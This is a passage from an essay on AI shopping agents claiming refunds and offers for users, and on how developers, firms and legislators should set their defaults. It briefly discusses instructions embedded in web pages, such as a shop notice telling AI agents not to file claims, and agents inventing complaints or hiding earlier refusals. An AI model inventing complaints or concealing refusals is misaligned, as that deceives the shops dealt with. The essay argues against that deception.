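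Developers can see the combined effect of their users' claims, but they have commercial reasons to make agents claim too aggressively or too gently, and shoppers never chose them to decide how generous shops should be. No single company controls the result, either. Under Anthropic's system, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users adjust it further within the limits operators set, so a money-saving app and a retailer could build agents with opposite defaults on the same model.

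Firms know their take-up rates and what their offers are for, and can put limits such as one claim per person in the terms. Agents should follow such limits, because these limits determine what the user is entitled to. But a notice on the returns page telling AI agents not to file claims restricts only who may help the user collect what she is entitled to. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions it finds in documents and web pages as information, not commands, and the 2025 Model Spec gave such text no authority by default. An agent should therefore tell its user about the notice and the risk that the shop will close her account, but should not treat the notice as an order. Courts may yet give firms more power over agents, depending on cases such as Amazon's against Perplexity.

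Legislators can bind every agent at once, which no single developer can do. A law that stopped agents from inventing complaints or hiding earlier refusals would remove the advantage of doing so. Legislators could also require developers to disclose payments from the shops their agents claim against, which would fit the duty of loyalty that Van Loo proposes. Legislators have less reason to decide how many refunds an agent may collect, because a shop can quickly change a voluntary promise. Where the law grants a right, such as the European right to withdraw from an online purchase, legislators have already decided how generous the seller must be, so an agent should not ration that right on the seller's behalf.

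For published offers, "claim everything" is a reasonable starting point if the agent asks about costly trials the user may never pay for and warns her when an order would disproportionately hurt a small seller. Goodwill refunds need a stricter default because they have no terms for a firm to tighten and few laws apply to them. The agent should seek one only after the user herself complains, describe the problem as she did, and mention any earlier refusal.
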